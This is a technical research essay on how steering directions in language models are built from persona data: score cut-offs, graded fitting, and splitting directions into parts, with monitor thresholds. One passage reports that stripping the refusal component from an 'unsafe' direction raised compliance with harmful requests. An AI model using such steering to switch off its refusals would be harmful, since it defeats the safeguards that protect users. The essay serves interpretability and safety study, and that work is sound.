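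Parts of wisdom probably work the same way. Recognising uncertainty is one of the Berlin criteria, but advice that consists only of doubts doesn't help anyone decide whether to leave a job. The psychologist's verdict is one person's opinion about one clinical trait, so it shows that such traits exist but not how common they are. A team can check for them by asking people to rate both the trait's strength and the response's quality. If quality peaks at a moderate strength, a high cut-off will remove some of the best examples.

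### Changing the cut-off itself

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published test of the cut-off in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*. They asked whether traits that go together in people's impressions of characters also have similar directions in a language model. For the human data, they used about 77 million ratings that volunteers in an online quiz had given fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave".

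Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct role-played the five characters with the most extreme ratings at each end of a scale. It answered three times as each character in each of ten situations, giving 150 responses per end. GPT-4.1-mini scored the responses from 0 for one end of the scale to 100 for the other. The team kept only the responses that scored below 30 or above 70, then computed the difference of means.

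They then made the filter stricter and rebuilt the directions for the 112 traits that still had enough examples. To compare the results with people's impressions, they calculated how similar each pair of traits was in the model and in the human ratings, and correlated the two sets of similarities. The last column uses the same method to compare each set of directions with the set from the original cut-off.

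| Responses kept | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with original cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30 and above 70 | 0.864 | 1.000 |
| Below 20 and above 80 | 0.865 | 0.998 |
| Below 10 and above 90 | 0.850 | 0.978 |
| 30 most extreme at each end | 0.854 | 0.980 |
| 20 most extreme at each end | 0.845 | 0.972 |
| 10 most extreme at each end | 0.832 | 0.958 |

Sharpening the contrast by moving the cut-offs from 30 and 70 to 20 and 80 made no real difference, and stricter rules slightly lowered the match with human ratings. Narrowing could explain the decline, but so could chance error, because ten responses give a much noisier average than 30. Comparing the ten most extreme responses with ten random ones would separate the two explanations. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for steering, though its scores estimate whether a model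 was trained on an example rather than how strongly the example shows a trait. The top-scoring examples steered one model about as well as random sets of the same size, but steered another less well, a loss that sample size can't explain.

The test by Geng and colleagues may also understate narrowing. They had saved activations only for responses that passed the original filter, so they could make the filter stricter but could not add back responses with middling scores. The 112 traits were those that the model could portray with very extreme scores, which probably excludes many subtle ones. The responses were likely to be stereotyped from the start, because the model was imitating the characters with the most extreme ratings. The comparison also covers only the relationships between traits, which could stay much the same if every direction shifted towards caricature in a similar way. The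 team did not use the directions for steering.

Another of their results supports starker contrasts. Across the 385 traits in the main analysis, traits matched human ratings better when the judge's average scores for the two ends were further apart before filtering (r = 0.31). This also compares different traits, so it has the same limit as the correlation across 50 behaviours. Geng and colleagues suggest that a small gap indicates noisy examples. But some of the worst matches were scales that barely describe a personality, such as "Coke" to "Pepsi", and no cut-off would fix those.

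Four people also checked the filter by reading 100 responses, including some that it had rejected. They chose which end of the scale each response showed or marked it as hard to tell. Among the responses that the filter kept, the majority choice matched the intended end in 79% of cases and the opposite end in 6%, and the other 15% were ambiguous. The filter was therefore good at removing reversed labels but much worse at removing unclear responses.

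The filter also removed some good examples. It kept 82% of the responses in which people saw the intended trait and 37% of the others. These rates imply that it discarded about 35 of the 100 responses, including about 11 in which people saw the trait. Geng and colleagues did not report whether those 11 had anything in common. If most of them showed the trait more subtly, the filter had narrowed the directions before the team tested any stricter cut-off.

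## Directions that keep partial or graded examples

Studies from 2025 and 2026 tried four alternatives to discarding middling responses: putting them in their own group, accepting them alongside the strong ones, weighting every response by its score, and splitting the finished direction into parts. None of the studies compared its method with an extremity filter, so they show what happens when partial examples stay in, but not how filtering them out would have changed the results.

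### A separate group for partial examples

To build their direction for the default assistant persona, Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a leviathan. Each model answered 240 questions under five instructions per character, for a total of 1,200 responses per character. A judge then rated whether the model played the character fully, somewhat or not at all. For each character, the team averaged the activations of full and partial performances separately, wherever a group had at least ten responses. One character could have two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot".

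The label "somewhat" means that the model still identifies itself as an AI but shows some of the character's attributes. For example, when the team told Gemma 2 27B to act as a judge, it called itself Judge LawBot, an AI designed to emulate the role. A model could reason exactly as a judge would and still get only this label. On a single scale from 0 to 100, such a response might score 60, the same as a weak attempt at the role.

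Lu and colleagues had the data to compare the two kinds of vector directly but did not do so. Two groups for each of 275 characters allow up to 550 vectors, and the models produced between 377 and 463, so each model had both kinds for at least 102 characters. Subtracting the "somewhat" vector from the "fully" vector for each of these characters would show whether the difference is always the same one, between being an AI and being someone else.

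Work on the Assistant Axis provides some indirect evidence. The axis is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of the "fully" vectors, so it leaves out partial performances. The team also computed the first principal component of all the vectors, including partial ones, to find the direction along which they vary most. At the middle layer, this component's cosine similarity with the axis was above 0.71 in all three models, and steering with either had similar effects. Including partial performances thus led to a broadly similar direction.

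That comparison changes the method as well as the examples. The partial vectors may also have helped create the result, because the labels "fully" and "somewhat" already separate character from assistant. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits, which had no such labels, and the leading component again ran from assistant-like traits such as *calm* to traits such as *flippant*.

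For wisdom, it would be useful to record why a response falls short, so that a team can tell restraint from evasion when both get middling scores. Asking the judge for a category as well as a score takes little extra work. Collecting enough responses in each category takes more work, but a team needs many because an average over ten responses has about 11 times as much chance error as an average over 1,200.

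### Accepting weak examples

Jeong and colleagues used the 50-point gap rule for their 20 assistant traits but a much more lenient filter for their main direction, which represents the role of the user. They wanted a user-role direction because developers often test AI systems on simulated users, and models playing users tend to be too cooperative.

The team started by sorting real conversations between people and chatbots into 24 types. In the pool they sampled from, the three most common types made up 41% of the conversations. A random sample of 720 would have contained, on average, less than one conversation of the rarest type, requests for audio, video and similar media. The team instead took 30 conversations of each type, which directly protects topic coverage regardless of any later filtering.

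The model then wrote short reflections on each conversation, some from the user's perspective and some from the assistant's. GPT 5 Mini labelled each reflection as representing its role strongly, weakly or not at all, and the team kept the strong and weak ones. The direction is the average difference between the user's and the assistant's reflections on the same conversation.

A "weak" reflection could be generic, loosely tied to the conversation or mixed with the other role's perspective. Mixed reflections should do little harm because, like random label errors, they mainly shorten the vector, which the team rescaled before steering. Generic reflections are riskier because they may share a style. In one example from the paper, a user had asked for a message congratulating a graduate. In the reflection, the user praises the chatbot's draft for capturing "the emotional weight of the moment",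 which sounds more like a reviewer than someone who needed the message.

The direction worked despite the weak examples. Thirty people rated how much the model's requests resembled a real user's, meaning how short, casual and sparing with detail they were. The average rating rose from 2.23 out of 5 without steering to 3.77 at the strongest setting. The team could have built a stricter version without new data by using only the "strong" reflections.

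### Exaggeration without a strict filter

Steering with this direction also exaggerated some behaviour. Jeong and colleagues had the model play a confused student in a mathematics lesson and compared its messages with those of people in the same lessons. They steered with

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

so a strength α of 0.3 adds a vector 30% as long as the activation itself. The table shows how many messages contained each behaviour.

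| Behaviour | People | Unsteered | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 40.5% | 45.7% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 7.5% | 18.9% |
| Mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 14.8% | 16.8% | 24.7% |
| Question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.6% | 77.3% | 73.2% |

The team reports that steering exaggerated the instructed behaviour by 17.9 percentage points on average. This matches the average gap between the last column and the figures for people, counting the shortfall in misunderstanding as negative. But the same calculation gives 7.2 points for the unsteered model. Half of the total at α = 0.3 comes from questions, which the model already asked twice as often as people did and which steering hardly changed. Part of the 17.9 points therefore comes from how the model responds to the instruction to act confused, not from the direction.

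Steering strength explains some of the rest. Doubt and mistakes barely rose at α = 0.1 but rose sharply at 0.3. Steering also overshot in other tests. At α = 0.4, requests scored as even more like a user's, but they were very short and mostly repeated the task's wording.

Strength can't be the only cause, however. Misunderstanding came close to the human rate only at α = 0.3, where doubt was already 23.5 points too high. Changing α strengthens or weakens all of a direction's effects together, so no setting would have matched both human rates. The direction produced the wrong mix of behaviours for this task. Narrowing would also have that effect, although the filter here was lenient.

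Steering also made the model less sensitive to whether the assistant had failed. In another test, the model predicted when real users would abandon a conversation. Without steering, it predicted an early exit in 27% of conversations that had ended normally and 52% of those in which the assistant had failed. At α = 0.3, it did so in 56% and 68%, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 25 to 12 percentage points.

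Strong steering also produced theatrical responses for Lu and colleagues, who built their axis using only full performances of a role. When Gemma was playing a judge and was steered away from the assistant, it stopped presenting itself as LawBot and announced, "I am the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft". Exaggeration therefore occurs with both strict and lenient selection, and these studies can't show whether a strict filter makes it worse. To test this fairly, researchers would build a strict and a lenient direction from the same responses and adjust their strengths until both produced the same amount of the trait, such as doubt. If the strict direction then caused more mistakes or stranger prose, the filter would be responsible.

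Lu and colleagues also tried an alternative to a fixed push, which they call activation capping. It sets a minimum τ for the reading along the axis and changes only activations that fall below it:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

If τ is 5, a reading of 3 rises to 5, while a reading of 7 stays at 7. Capping several layers at once reduced harmful responses to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability. The team set τ at the 25th percentile of readings across 912,000 responses, which ranged from ordinary assistant answers to role-play. Middling examples are useful for setting such a threshold, even if a team leaves them out when computing the direction, because the team couldn't tell from extremes alone where the normal range ends.

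### Fitting a direction to graded scores

A difference of means gives a response that scores 60 the same weight as one that scores 95. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) used the scores themselves to look for directions for the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness.

Llama 3.3 70B filled in a 50-statement personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, choosing one of five answers to each statement and briefly explaining its choice. As Logan Roy, the ruthless father in *Succession*, the model strongly agreed with "I feel little concern for others." As the gangster Tony Soprano, it disagreed but added that he wouldn't go out of his way for just anyone. A filter that kept only the strongest answers would discard Soprano's.

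The model then answered ten ordinary questions in a manner consistent with each character's explanations. For each trait, Frising and Balcells averaged the activations of all characters with the same score and fitted a straight line by least squares:

$$s_i = w^{\top} a_i + b + \varepsilon_i$$

Here sᵢ is a trait score, aᵢ is the average activation of the characters with that score, w is the trait direction vector, b is a constant and εᵢ is the error. Averaging first gives every score equal weight, so a score with only one character counts as much as a score with 30.

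A close fit to these data would prove little, because many different vectors would fit them perfectly. Ten statements per trait with five possible answers each give at most 41 different totals, while this model's activations have 8,192 dimensions. The directions therefore have to be tested on new material. Frising and Balcells asked the model to respond in line with adjectives that psychologists associate with the high or low end of each trait. The directions separated the two kinds of adjective cleanly, most clearly in the middle and later layers.

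Steering worked only when the model had to choose the five statements that best described it from five extraverted and five introverted ones. Its choices moved steadily from introverted to extraverted as steering strength increased, at least with the most reliable version of the direction. When the prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any strength. It also did little to open-ended answers, though the researchers only inspected these by eye.

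Frising and Balcells suggest that an average over many characters may not correspond to any personality the model can express. A middling extraversion score could describe someone who is moderately sociable everywhere or someone who is loud at parties and silent with strangers. Keeping middling examples does not help much if the analysis averages characters who got middling scores for different reasons.

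Two technical choices could also explain the weak steering. The researchers added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, whereas Jeong and colleagues added theirs at every token. They also fitted the line from activations to scores, which finds a direction that predicts the score well. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best directions for detecting truthfulness were not the best for steering it. Fitting the line the other way, from scores to activations, gives a graded version of the difference of means:

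$$v = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)\,h_i}{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}$$

where hᵢ is the activation of response i and s̄ is the average score. Each response counts in proportion to its distance from the average score, so one that scores exactly the average has no influence. Fitting a line therefore reduces the weight of the middle without a sharp cut-off.

In the earlier politeness example, adding 100 rude replies to the 60 courteous and 40 tactful ones lowers the average score to 49, so each courteous reply (scoring 90) has a weight of 41 and each tactful reply (scoring 60) has a weight of 11.

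| Method | Influence of courteous replies | Influence of tactful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, all replies | 60% | 40% |
| Line fitted to every score | 85% | 15% |
| Difference of means, 50-point gap | 100% | 0% |

The fitted line keeps some of tact's original influence, but less than half. That is reasonable if tactful replies really are less polite. If the judge merely fails to detect tact, the line reproduces the judge's bias in a milder form, and an unfiltered difference of means would be better.

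The method needs a judge whose scores are meaningful across the whole range, not just at the ends. It also needed 20,300 questionnaire answers in Frising and Balcells's study. They compared their directions only with a method that ignores the scores. They could have shown what the graded scores added by dropping the middle third of the characters and refitting the line.

### Splitting a direction into parts

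A single direction can still blur the differences between examples when more of them are kept. Jeong and colleagues gave each simulated student a personal profile and found that steering made the students more like users in general and less like particular people. A judge ranked four versions of each conversation, each steered at a different strength, by how clearly they showed features of the profile. The most strongly steered version came last in 38 to 39% of the rankings, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

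*Disentangling Steering Vectors* describes a way to recover separate directions from the same data. The method first takes the activation at each token of the positive texts and subtracts the most similar activation from a batch of negative texts. This produces many small difference vectors, in which much of what each pair of tokens shares has cancelled out.

Next, the researchers train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that learns a list of directions and rebuilds each input by adding up a few of them:

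$$\hat x = \sum_{j=1}^{16} f_j(x)\, w_j, \qquad f_j(x) \ge 0$$

Each wⱼ is a candidate part of the original direction, and fⱼ(x) is the amount of that part in the difference vector x. The list had 16 parts, about four of which were active for each input. A language model described what each part did by comparing steered and unsteered answers. Other judges removed parts that were irrelevant, poorly described or redundant.

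The researchers applied the method to two broad contrasts: medical research questions and answers versus general instructions, and unsafe versus safe responses. In one layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, the medical direction split into cell signalling, treatments, research findings and diseases. The unsafe direction split into topics such as hacking, explosives and manipulative relationships, depending on the model and layer.

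The unsafe examples had already been filtered for extremity, since the dataset grades severity from 0 to 3 and the researchers used only responses graded 0 or 3. The unsafe direction still contained a part that made the model call requests illegal or decline to give details. In three of the four combinations of model and layer, steering with the whole direction did not raise compliance with harmful requests. Removing the refusal part raised the compliance score from 0.057 to 0.352 in one case, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by much less in the others. Extreme examples can evidently contain parts that work against each other, and filtering only by overall severity won't separate them.

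### Narrower counts as purer

The researchers call a direction purer if it has a narrower, more consistent effect. To measure this, they steered answers to 128 varied instructions with the direction, had a judge name the most prominent new concept in each answer, and calculated how similar the named concepts were.

| Contrast | Model and layer | One broad direction | Average of the parts | Number of parts |
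|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 | 4 |
| Medical | Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 | 4 |
| Medical | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 | 2 |
| Medical | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 13 | 0.504 | 0.438 | 7 |
| Unsafe | Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 20 | 0.241 | 0.423 | 5 |
| Unsafe | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 0.193 | 0.551 | 6 |
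| Unsafe | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 0.155 | 0.291 | 4 |

The parts were more consistent in seven of the eight rows. The exception was layer 13 of Qwen, where the "unsafe" direction was mostly about cyberattacks, so it scored 0.504, higher than the average of its parts. That narrowness counts as purity under this measure, even though the direction covers too little for someone who wants a direction for unsafe responses in general.

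Several narrow directions can still cover a broad trait if there is one for each kind of example. The researchers concede that their directions do not cover all the medical concepts in the data. One part amounted to frequent use of the word "patients". A longer list of candidates produced more parts and finer ones, but the researchers do not know how long the list would need to be for full coverage, or whether full coverage is possible.

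The method also uses far more data than the usual recipe. The researchers sampled 8,192 examples for each side of a contrast, compared with the usual few hundred responses per trait. Judges describe, score and select the parts, and there are no human annotations to check them against. The parts also depend partly on the data sample and the starting point of training.

A team could use the parts to look for narrowing without steering with any of them. Averaging the equation above over a set of examples gives

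$$\bar x \approx \sum_j \bar f_j\, w_j$$

so the average amount f̄ⱼ shows how much each part contributes to the overall direction. The team would train the autoencoder on all its responses, then calculate these averages with and without the filter. If the part for restraint fell from 0.30 to 0.05 while the part for aphorisms doubled, the filter would have narrowed the direction, and the team would know how.

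### One broad direction or several narrow ones

A monitor can work much better with several directions than with one, but each additional direction adds false alarms. Suppose that the three kinds of wise response from the earlier example have nothing in common in the model's activations. Each lies 3 units from other text along its own direction, and readings vary by 1 unit in every direction. If the monitor is allowed to wrongly flag 1% of other text in total, each of three separate detectors needs a higher threshold than a single detector would.

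| Monitor | Aphorisms caught | Practical advice caught | Restraint caught | All wise responses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, all responses | 9% | 54% | 19% | 35% |
| One direction, scores above 80 | 57% | 24% | 3% | 24% |
| Three directions, one per kind | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% |

The advantage of three directions over one shrinks when the kinds have more in common. With a cosine of 0.5 between them, one direction built from all the responses would catch 56% of wise responses, and three directions would catch about 65%. Splitting the kinds too finely would also make the monitor catch fewer. With 16 detectors for only three kinds that have nothing in common, the thresholds would have to rise again, and the monitor would catch only 42%.

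Steering with several directions is harder because someone has to choose between them. Adding them together recreates a broad direction. Using one alone gives the same kind of answer to every question, which scores well on the purity measure but is rarely wise. Someone deciding whether to leave a job to care for a sick father may need practical advice about unpaid leave in one reply and restraint in the next. Narrow directions would help only if the team had a good way to tell which one suited the conversation.
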